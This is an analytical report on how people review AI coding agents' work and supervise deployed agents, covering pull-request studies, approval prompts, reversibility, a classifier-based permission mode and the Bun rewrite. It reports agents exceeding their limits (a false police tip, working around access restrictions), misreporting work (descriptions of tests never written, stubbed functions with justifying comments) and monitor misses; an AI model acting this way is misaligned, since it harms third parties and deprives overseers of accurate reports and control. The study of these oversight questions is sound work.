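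Keeping changes small has some support from researchers with no commercial interest in it. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2017 paper by dos Santos and Nunes, who found that larger patches worsened every outcome they treated as a sign of effective review. But the 2023 paper also notes that most open-source projects set no upper limit on patch size.

### Size and acceptance in the Linux kernel

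Size seems to matter much less for whether a project accepts a change. In *Will My Patch Make It?*, Jiang, Adams and German (2013) studied eight years of Linux kernel patches by matching the e-mails that developers sent to mailing lists for review with the code that later reached the official version. About a third of the patches were accepted, most of them after three to six months.

For every quarter from 2005 to 2012, Jiang and colleagues built decision trees, which sort patches by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patch has more than 50 lines. They then looked at which questions mattered most in the sorting. The author's record of accepted patches, the number of earlier versions and the number of people who had discussed the patch all mattered a great deal. Size, the number of files, and whether the author had split the work into a series of smaller patches mattered only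 in the early years. However, size was linked to how long reviewing took.

This result is compatible with the Cisco study, because accepting a patch is different from finding its defects. A large patch may contain more faults, which makes rejection more likely, but reviewers may also miss more of them, which makes acceptance more likely. The two effects could cancel out. Most kernel patches were also small, with a median of 77 lines in 2012, so the data mainly compare sizes that Smart Bear would have considered acceptable. Jiang and colleagues also counted a patch as accepted if the changes to even one of its files were merged, which gave patches that touched many files more chances to be counted.

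A patch can also fail because nobody reviews it. *Learning From Developers* (2026) analysed 1,633 kernel patches and found no recorded review for 53.2% of them. Maintainers, the people in charge of each part of the kernel, responded to 23.2%. The paper attributes the lack of review to a shortage of experts. Smaller patches would ease that shortage only if they let less expert reviewers take part.

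Results from other projects are mixed. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites research on Eclipse and Mozilla in which reviewers rejected only 0.3% of the rejected patches for being too large. One study of two smaller projects found that patches of up to about 20 lines were more likely to be accepted, but could not establish that size affected how long acceptance took. In another project, larger pull requests took longer to review.

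### Merged within a minute

Most research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset from GitHub. Li, Zhang and Hassan described the dataset in July 2025, so today's agents may behave differently. Researchers usually study the part that covers popular projects, which has about 33,600 pull requests from five agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports how many pull requests each agent submitted and how many the projects merged into their code. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) gives the median time until a project merged or closed a pull request, and the number of comments from people. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Pham and colleagues, January 2026) reports how many were merged within a minute, using a slightly larger sample of 33,707.

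| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Median time to merge or close | Merged within a minute | Human comments per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | about 1 minute | 42.9% | 0.2 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 13 hours | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 8.9 hours | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 54 minutes | not given | 0.8 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 2 hours | 2.9% | 2.0 |

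Across all agents, 28.3% of pull requests merged within a minute, and about 98% of these came from Codex. The immediate merges were smaller than the rest (a median of 68 changed lines against 104) and touched critical configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%), which fits Dao and colleagues' interpretation that agents do well on narrow tasks that need no discussion. But the ease of the task cannot be the main explanation, because the other agents also did many small tasks and projects almost never merged their work immediately.

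At 500 lines an hour, the fastest review speed Smart Bear recommends, 68 lines take about eight minutes to read. Someone who merged such a change within a minute therefore either read it before opening the pull request or barely read it. A developer working alone with an agent may check the code in the agent's own window and use the pull request only to file it. Another may trust the agent and merge the code almost unread. Both cases look the same in the dataset.

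Dao and colleagues also describe ghosting, in which an agent abandons its work after a reviewer asks for something. They count a rejected pull request as ghosted if a person had given feedback and no new code followed for more than 14 days. They write in their summary that agents frequently fail in this way, but the rate was 3.8% of the 2,364 pull requests with human feedback, or about 90 cases. The rate was highest for Codex, at 10%. Some ghosting may not be the agent's doing, because an agent stops working when the person who started it loses interest.

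### Predicting which changes will take effort

If maintainers knew which pull requests would take a lot of effort to review, they could ask for a smaller or clearer version first. Dao and colleagues trained a model to predict this from what is visible when a pull request arrives, such as the number of changed lines and files, the file types and the length of the description. They defined effort as the number of reviews and comments, and called the top 20% of pull requests *high cost*.

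The model's reported AUC (area under the curve) is 0.96. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high-review-effort pull request a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gets 1.

A model with a high AUC can still miss many high-effort pull requests when a maintainer has time to examine only those with the highest scores. Suppose two of ten pull requests are high-effort, and the model scores them 0.9 and 0.6. Of the other eight, one scores 0.7 and the rest score below 0.6. There are 16 ways to pair a high-effort pull request with an ordinary one, and the model ranks 15 of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. If the maintainer can examine only the top 20%, she sees the pull requests that scored 0.9 and 0.7 and finds one of the two high-effort ones.

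With the same 20% budget, Dao and colleagues' model identified 69% of the high-effort pull requests. If 200 of 1,000 pull requests need high effort to review, a maintainer who examines the 200 with the highest scores will find 138 of them and miss 62. A random 200 would include about 40.

Most of this success comes from the size of the change. The number of changed lines alone gave an AUC of 0.93 when the researchers trained on older pull requests and tested on newer ones. When they tested on projects not included in training, size alone fell to 0.65 and the full model to 0.83. A project adopting such a model should expect results closer to the lower figures until it has trained the model on its own history.

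AUC also doesn't reflect how rare high-effort pull requests are. Among pull requests of fewer than 51 lines, the model's AUC was again 0.96, but only 3.5% of the fifth it ranked highest (about 12 of 340) required high review effort. Very few small changes attract much discussion, so a warning about one is nearly always a false alarm. Among changes of 124 to 324 lines, half of the warnings were correct.

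Dao and colleagues suggest that maintainers could use the model to quickly reject low-quality work that would take a lot of effort to review. But the model predicts how much people and bots will write about a change, not its quality. A pull request that fixes a serious security hole may get 20 comments because the fix is important. A high score is a sensible reason to ask the contributor to explain or split the change, but not to reject it automatically.

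*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, July 2026) tried to predict more from similar information. Its best model correctly predicted whether a project would merge a pull request in 92.0% of cases. Always guessing "merged" would have been almost as accurate, because projects merged 91.8% of the pull requests. The model's AUC was 0.68, which means that, given one merged and one unmerged pull request, it ranked the unmerged one as more likely to be merged about a third of the time.

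Pansuriya and colleagues also tried to predict the exact number of comments and the time to merge. R² was 0.20 for comments and 0.12 for time, where 1 means every prediction is exact and 0 means the model does no better than always guessing the average. The predicted times were off by 24 hours on average. Picking out the most discussed fifth of pull requests is easier than predicting an exact number, which probably explains much of the contrast with Dao and colleagues' results. Size and the number of files helped to predict effort, while the length of the title and description mattered more for acceptance. Pansuriya and colleagues think that much of the remaining variation depends on whether a reviewer is free and how the project works, neither of which can be seen in the code.

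### Who reviews agents' work

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, May 2026) compares 9,616 pull requests from agents with 5,574 from people in the same projects. Comparing agents with people across different projects would be misleading, because projects differ so much in how they review.

| | From agents | From people |
|---|---|---|
| At least one recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
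| At least one person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Of those reviewed: only people took part | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Of those reviewed: only AI took part | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of human comments: instructions to an agent | 25.9% | 1.6% |

People took part about equally often in pull requests from agents and from people, but a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands, such as telling the agent to fix a failed check. Excluding those commands and messages to other automated tools, people wrote 0.43 comments per pull request from an agent and 0.74 per pull request from a person. These counts include plain approvals and thanks, so they overstate the amount of actual review. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and smaller changes would naturally attract fewer comments.

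Across all popular projects in AIDev, one study found human participation in only 15.9% of agents' pull requests and no recorded review in 61.4%. These figures probably understate review. The study analysed 39,122 comments, exactly the number of general comments in the dataset, so it appears to have left out formal reviews and comments on particular lines, which Watanabe and colleagues list separately. Watanabe and colleagues included all three kinds and found feedback from people on 22% of the same pull requests. Their figure still leaves out anyone who read the code and merged it without writing anything.

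Organisations that build AI systems review more of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations and counted formal reviews by a person other than the author. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use had such a review, and this share stayed level throughout the period. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive users of agents caused it.

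For example, suppose nine developers each submit 10 pull requests and colleagues review 80% of them. A tenth developer runs many agents and submits 210, of which colleagues review 30%. Colleagues then review only 45% of all the pull requests, yet the average developer's review rate is 75%. The 45% figure is the better guide to how much unreviewed code enters the project. In the actual data, the review rate for such "fleet operators" fell below 30%.

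The same paper found that people were writing fewer comments per 1,000 lines, which it presents as a sign of declining attention. This measure has the same weakness as Smart Bear's defect density. If agents submit longer changes, the rate falls even when reviewers write as many comments as before.

### Rounds of discussion

Reviewers often discuss a particular block of code in a thread attached to it. For *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 of these threads from 300 projects. Threads had 11.8% more comments when a person reviewed an agent's code than when a person reviewed another person's.

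Only 6,519 of the conversations, a small part of the large total, were about people reviewing agents' code. The absolute difference is also modest. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or one extra comment for every five conversations. Some of the extra comments came from the agents, which replied in about two thirds of cases. If a reviewer asks for a change and the agent answers "Done", that adds a round but takes the reviewer almost no effort.

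Other exchanges did waste people's time. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked the agent to put some changes in a separate pull request. The agent promised to create it, then said it could not create pull requests. The reviewer complained, "I wish you'd tell me *before* you offer."

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human code led to a correction straight after the first round of human comments, against 17.5% for agents' code. Two thirds of the conversations with agents were still going on at that point, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents ignore their reviewers. Among the agent conversations that ended there, about 52% led to a correction, slightly more than for human code.

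About 31% of people's comments on human code were questions about what the code does or the reasons for it, compared with 17% of their comments on agents' code. This may be because agents' code is clearer, or because reviewers see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Haider and Zimmermann of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which people often raised documentation, code style, testing and security as well as correctness.

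AI reviewers also add to comment counts, so a pull request with ten comments may have had only one attentive reader, or none. AI reviewers started more than half of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, and around 86% of those ended after the AI's first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested.

### Descriptions that help and descriptions that mislead

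A good description should make a change easier to understand, and it may also attract reviewers. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes from earlier research that small changes and long descriptions are more likely to attract them. Duma and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pirouzkhah and others, who found that pull requests got more engagement and merged more often when the author stated what kind of feedback they wanted.

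Watanabe and colleagues found that agents' changes tended to get faster responses and decisions when their descriptions were more structured. But Codex was the only one of the five agents that often used headings and lists. It also made smaller changes, and projects merged many of them within a minute. Comparing structured with unstructured descriptions therefore largely means comparing Codex with the other four agents, and the headings may not have affected the speed. Watanabe and colleagues say that simpler changes or better code could explain the link.

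*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examined descriptions that do not match the code. Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others. The mismatched ones that merged took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. The association remained after controlling for size, number of files, task type and agent, so it is better evidence than the comparison of writing styles.

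It still doesn't prove that the description caused the rejection. An agent that describes tests it never wrote has submitted unfinished work, which a reviewer could reject for that reason alone. In such cases, a low acceptance rate is good news because it means reviewers noticed the missing tests. The 115 mismatched pull requests that projects accepted are more worrying, and it would be useful to know whether the reviewers realised the descriptions were wrong.

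An accurate description could also make reviewers less careful. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer through the code, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. AgileConnection suggests that authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that reviewers may have checked only that the code did what the notes said. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or asked about other lines. Conley favours the second and points out that the report gives no figure for how often reviewers found defects in the lines with notes.

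The second explanation is the greater concern for agents. A person who explains their own code has to think it through again, but a model may generate a fluent description without checking anything. One-sided arguments swayed people in Palod and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that readers would not always notice.

### What the usual measures leave out

The shop's refund change shows how all these measures can make a careful review look worse than a careless one. Suppose the developer merges the 600 lines after 40 seconds without a comment, and the reversed fee goes live. The records show an accepted change, no discussion, no extra rounds and a very short wait. Suppose instead that she reads the code carefully, finds the reversed fee, writes five comments, waits two days for a correction and then rejects the change because it also deducts the delivery charge twice. The records then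 show a rejected change, more discussion, an extra round and a longer wait.

| Measure | What it leaves out | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | Reading that leads to no comment | Bots, instructions to agents, how important the change is |
| Rounds of discussion | How long each round takes and how hard it is | Automatic replies, reviewers who give up |
| Time to merge | Time actually spent reading, and all rejected changes | Nights, queues, automatic tests, release dates |
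| Acceptance | Faults that the reviewer missed | Duplicate work, the author's reputation, project rules |

Acceptance can also change while the code stays the same. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research by Afroz and colleagues on 294 projects under pressure from AI-generated contributions. The merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected, and some projects adopted defensive practices to protect their reviewers. A project may now refuse a careful newcomer's pull request that it would have accepted three years earlier.

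Researchers could learn more by following each change after it merges and recording whether it later needed a repair, as Rahman and colleagues did in their study of file order. This would include some of the errors that review missed. But a later repair may fix a fault that was there before the change, and a fault that nobody notices won't be repaired. In a project where agents write the code and hardly anyone reads it, many faults could go unnoticed for a long time.

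## Deployed agents: approvals, reversible actions and individual cases

Repositories record the changes an agent submits, but not every command it ran or message it sent. Companies that operate agents have logs of those actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses such logs to study how closely people supervise its model Claude. Some of the data is a random sample of 998,481 *tool calls* (single actions, such as running code or sending an e-mail) from the public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The rest comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish.

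For privacy reasons nobody read the sampled calls. Claude classified them instead, using the instructions and conversation that came before each one. By its estimate:

- 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way
- 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval
- people were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler

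The figures for human involvement are upper bounds. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. This could happen, for example, when the conversation contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating. However, a customer's staff may review the results later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Some of the actions were also probably tests with no real effect.

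The 0.8% looks reassuring partly because agents take so many harmless actions. An agent that reads 124 files and then e-mails a customer has taken 125 actions, and 0.8% of them are irreversible. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one irreversible action. The actual share of tasks with an irreversible action could be much lower than 55%, because some agents take far more of these actions than others (an agent that answers customers sends far more messages than one that edits code), but it could still be far above 0.8%.

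A more useful figure would be how often somebody checked the irreversible actions, of which the sample contains about 8,000. If people were involved in 73% of these too, about 2,200 went ahead without anyone. The real number could be close to zero if companies reserve their staff's attention for irreversible actions, or much higher if they automate routine ones such as e-mails.

### Approving less and interrupting more

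By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

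Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. If this interpretation is right, experienced users may be supervising just as well with less effort.

The same figures are also consistent with weaker supervision. Without approvals, the agent starts to act on more mistakes, and users interrupt the ones they notice. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which Anthropic acknowledges would require more human input. Many interruptions aren't made to catch a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. If the same proportions hold for experienced users,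 they supplied context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

The experienced users may also have differed from newer users from the start. The auto-approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may always have been more willing to let it run without approving each action.

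Data from Anthropic's own staff give some support to the favourable interpretation. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded. To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many faulty actions occurred and what share of them users stopped. Nine interruptions in 100 turns would be excellent if there were ten faulty actions, but poor if there were ninety.

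Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. The user then has a specific question to answer, which should be easier than watching for anything that might go wrong, but Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can mean

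In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. That is plausible, but the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether it is happening. The rate depends on three unknown quantities:

acceptance rate = (1 − q)(1 − f) + qm

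where q is the share of proposed actions that the user ought to reject, f is the false-alarm rate and m is the miss rate. Many combinations give 93%. Here are four ways in which a user could accept 930 of 1,000 prompts:

| Bad actions among the 1,000 | What the user does | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Rejects exactly the bad actions | 0% | 0% |
| 140 | Rejects half of the bad actions | 50% | 0% |
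| 10 | Rejects all the bad actions and 60 sound ones | 0% | 6% |
| 70 | Rejects 7% at random without reading | 93% | 7% |

Other data from the same logs could help tell these users apart. A user who accepts 99% of harmless commands but only 40% of dangerous ones is clearly noticing the difference. If a user approves a twenty-line command in half a second, they have not read it.

Approval prompts can still be useful when users accept 93% of them. Users reject about one in 14, so if the rejections are justified, the prompts prevent about ten unwanted actions in a task with 140 prompts. A stronger objection to asking at every step is that it spreads users' attention evenly over actions that differ greatly in importance. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that constant approval can become a habit, and that people should instead concentrate on steps that are consequential and hard to reverse,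 that are highly uncertain, or that affect someone other than the user.

Suppose that while changing the shop's refund code, the agent reads 200 files, makes 80 edits and runs 20 commands. If it asks for approval before every edit and command, a developer with 20 minutes to spare has 12 seconds for each of the 100 requests. If it asks only before commands, she has a minute for each and can review the edits later as a finished change.

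Anthropic advises against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but the example supports its argument as long as the shop can still undo unapproved edits.

### Exact undo, compensation and no undo

Some actions allow an exact undo, some allow only compensation and some allow neither, a distinction reflected in Waghmare and Sufi's classes. One fault can involve all three. After a week with the reversed restocking fee, the shop can restore the old code, because version control keeps every earlier version. It can return the $5 fees, but the customers have still been without the money and may not shop there again. It can't unsend the e-mails that told them the wrong amount. A "roll back" button may restore only the code.

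The shop can sometimes limit the damage from an action it cannot undo. If the agent publishes a password, the shop can change it, but anyone who used it in the meantime has already seen the data it protected.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Only 2 clearly showed ways to recover from an action, while 40 clearly showed control over the agent's tools and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Products may have undo functions that these documents leave out, but a company that chooses an agent from its documentation will often learn more about what the agent can do than about how to reverse its actions.

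### How long an undo remains possible

An undo also has a deadline. Call the time it takes to detect a fault D, the time it takes to carry out the undo R, and the period in which the undo works U. The shop can reverse the action only if

D + R ≤ U

For example, suppose the shop's bank can cancel a payment for 24 hours and does so instantly, so that R is zero. Suppose also that an undetected fault is equally likely to come to light in any hour, and takes T hours to detect on average. The share of faults that the shop detects in time is then 1 − e^(−U/T):

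| Average time to detection | Faults detected within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 6 hours | 98% |
| 24 hours | 63% |
| 3 days | 28% |
| 30 days | 3% |

If a shop can cancel a payment for a day, it must find a fault within that day to reverse the payment. This is practical if it checks its payments several times a day, but not if it checks them monthly. The shop can either detect faults sooner or extend the time it has to undo an action. For example, if it holds outgoing e-mails for an hour, it can stop any of them during that hour, although customers get their answers later.

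The period can also end early if a colleague edits the same file after the agent did, because restoring the old copy would erase the later edit, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

### Reversible steps with an irreversible result

Whether an action is reversible can depend on other actions. Suppose an agent deletes the backup of a shop's customer list to free up space. The shop can reverse this by making a new backup from the original. The agent then overwrites the original, which would be reversible if the backup still existed. Each step looks safe to anyone who assumes the other copy is there, but after both steps the list is gone.

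Agents that share files can produce such combinations by accident. Jarred Sumner, the creator of the software project Bun, recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he had many copies of Claude working in the same folder. About two minutes after the start, one agent ran a command that sets unsaved edits aside. Another ran the command that brings them back, and then came a third command that discards all unsaved edits. The third command could erase the edits only because the second had put them back in the folder. Sumner then banned these commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the project.

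Anthropic's sample of API calls can't reveal such combinations. Claude had access to the conversation that led up to each call, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into sessions or reconstruct their combined effect. The 0.8% therefore counts only actions that appeared irreversible individually, and the share of irreversible results could be higher.

### Sorting actions into tiers

If actions differ this much in how easily someone can undo them, it makes sense to check them differently, much as IT departments require different approvals for routine and risky changes. Claude Code's *auto mode*, which Anthropic built as an alternative to constant prompts, has three tiers:

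| Tier | Examples | Check before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that change nothing | Reading and searching files | None |
| Edits inside the project | Changing source code | None, because people can review them through version control |
| Everything else | Running commands, fetching web pages, changing files elsewhere | An AI classifier allows or blocks the action |

Users can also add their own rules that always allow certain actions. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any command, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

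The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If the decision is to block, it examines the action again with written reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. People in Palod and colleagues' experiment had no such protection from one-sided arguments. The classifier also treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. This helps catch some of the combinations that checking commands one at a time would miss.

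In tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude actions that no one noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to catch too.

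In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts, but arguably worse for people who carefully read every one. How it compares with a typical user is unknown, because the 93% acceptance rate does not measure how often people approve dangerous actions.

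Tiering also assumes that actions in the lower tiers are harmless. Reading a file changes nothing, but it can put a password into the agent's working text, and a later action could send it elsewhere. An edit under version control is easy to undo only until something uses it. If the shop's system automatically deploys every saved change, editing the refund rule is no longer a second-tier action, because customers may receive wrong refunds within minutes. Version control also lets people review an edit later, but somebody still has to do it.

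### Measuring reversibility

A team could measure the share of actions that it can reverse within a day, but the result depends heavily on what it counts. Suppose the shop's agent takes 1,000 actions in 20 tasks: 800 reads, 150 edits, 40 database changes and 10 e-mails to customers, with each e-mail in a different task. If the shop can reverse everything except the e-mails within a day, then 99% of all actions are reversible, but only 95% of those that changed something, and only half of the tasks are fully reversible. Including reads inflates the result, and the share of tasks is the most useful of these figures for deciding how much to delegate.

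The team should test the figure by undoing a random sample of actions on a copy of the system, since a backup that nobody has tried to restore may not work. If 59 attempts all succeed, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such attempts would fail. Undoing whole tasks as well as single actions would expose problems caused by combinations of actions, like the deleted backup.

Several other measures would cover what this one leaves out:

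- the time from a faulty action to its detection, including the slowest cases as well as the average
- the share of known faults that the team detected while an undo was still possible
- the share of irreversible actions that a person or an independent program checked beforehand
- the cost of compensation for each fault

None of these measures includes undetected faults. The simple shares also give a misdirected newsletter the same weight as a misdirected bank transfer, so a team should report the most harmful actions separately.

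### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled out the site's form as if it might have information about the case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

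*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and the Associated Press report both give 7 October as the date the police were told. Detection took 72 days and, using the 7 October date, notification took another nine, 81 in all. The police called this a "two-month delay" and said it was unacceptable.

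Anyone who saw that the agent was about to send a homicide tip during a test would have stopped it in seconds, without knowing anything about the case. The long delay therefore probably occurred because nobody looked at the action, not because it was hard to understand. A rule blocking every form submission to outside websites during tests would also have stopped it, without anyone having to judge whether the tip was true.

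The delay also made withdrawing the tip useless. If the site had forwarded it, Anthropic could have withdrawn it on the same day, perhaps before a detective read it. After 72 days, investigators might already have spent time on it or questioned somebody. The spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, prevented this.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident, including cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have, or worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. The company says the known cases had minimal real-world effect. Before the report came out, the police said that their own safeguards had limited the harm but did not make the false tip less serious. The actual harm was small, but it is a poor estimate of the harm from the next such action, which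 may reach a site with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This prevents all such actions without anyone having to review them, but the company can no longer observe in these tests how its agents behave on real websites.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

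The Bun project had far more work to check than a single web form, but much better ways to check it. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. In May 2026, Sumner used about 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects code with many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Eleven days after starting, Sumner merged a change that added just over a million lines.

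Nobody read all of it. At 500 lines an hour, the fastest speed that Smart Bear recommends, a million lines would take one person about a year of full-time work. Sumner relied on several kinds of check:

| Who or what checked | What it checked |
|---|---|
| Rust's compiler | All the code, revealing about 16,000 errors that the agents then fixed |
| Bun's existing tests | How the program behaves, with 57,337 to 60,624 tests on each of three systems for which Sumner gives counts |
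| AI reviewers | Each batch of changes, with at least two reviewers told to look for faults |
| Sumner | The translation rules, the agents' output, the AI reviewers' work and a large but unspecified part of the code |

The tests were the strongest evidence. They existed before the translation and were written in a third language, so they could check the old and new programs in the same way. All of them passed on six platforms before the merge, and the team did not skip or delete any. The refund change lacks this advantage, because the shop wants the new code to behave differently and the agent may write both the code and the tests.

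The AI reviewers saw only the changed code and not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. In one case they noticed that code which had compiled without errors released memory while another program was still using it. Sumner does not report how many faults the reviewers missed. The reviewers were copies of the same model as the writers, so they may have shared some of the writers' blind spots, unlike the compiler and the tests.

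Sumner spent much of his time on the process rather than on individual lines of code. Before the translation began, he discussed the rules with Claude for about three hours, read through the resulting guide and tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. The guide also made later review easier. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, it required the agents to leave a note wherever they had restructured code in a particular way, so that people comparing the versions would not be confused.

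When Sumner found a fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. Before merging, he made sure the tests were really running and tried the program himself.

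The team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. In one case, the Zig version put a necessary step inside a check that always runs. Rust removes the equivalent check from the released program, including the step inside it. Keeping the two versions similar made them easy to compare side by side, but it also made this kind of fault almost invisible to a reader.

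Another fault was visible in the code. An agent had used 64 as a temporary value where the original used 2,048, and had labelled it a stand-in in a comment. The value stayed in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that limit. As in the experiments with web agents, the record contained evidence of the error, but nobody acted on it in time. A program that searches for such comments before each merge would be easy to add.

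The 19 faults are not enough to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many others remain. The account also comes from an Anthropic employee writing about an Anthropic model. But people outside the team can test the result. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed Claude Code program, which indicates that the new version of Bun was in everyday use.

Sumner also kept merging separate from releasing. The merge on 14 May committed the team to the Rust version, but Claude Code did not start using it until 17 June. In July, other users could still choose between the last Zig version and a preview of the Rust version. Anyone who hit a bug in the preview could go back to the Zig version while the team fixed it.

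## Surveys: what reviewers and organisations report

Researchers have to ask reviewers which changes they found easy to review and what evidence they would have liked to see, because repositories and logs record only what reviewers did.

### What reviewers call easy

Ram and colleagues first read 43 sources (22 academic papers and 21 blogs, white papers and project guidelines) and sorted the advice into ten themes, such as size, description and tests. In interviews, ten developers, including people from Google, Microsoft and the open-source Spring Framework, then reviewed real changes and explained what made each one easy or hard to review. Finally, the researchers built a tool that asked reviewers to give a change they had just reviewed one to five stars. It collected ratings of 98 changes from 35 reviewers in nine projects.

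From this they defined reviewability as how well a change is:

- explained, both in its description and in its history of intermediate steps
- properly sized and self-contained
- aligned with the project's style

The evidence for the definition is stronger on description and size than on style and history. Nine of the ten interviewees wanted the description to give the reason for the change. The tenth preferred to rely on the code, because "the code cannot lie and users do lie". Interviewees gave 250 lines as a rule of thumb for the largest reviewable change. The ratings support both points. Small changes and well-described changes mostly got four or five stars, though one small change without a description got one star. Complaints about style were spread evenly across changes with one to four stars, and complaints about a messy history were not associated with low ratings. Those parts of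 the definition rest mainly on the interviews and the earlier literature.

Tests hardly affected the ratings. Most of the changes had no tests, and most of those still got four or five stars. Nine of the ten interviewees said they only glanced at whether tests were there and how much of the code the tests covered, but all ten said tests influenced whether they accepted a change. Tests therefore seem to have affected acceptance more than how easy the review felt.

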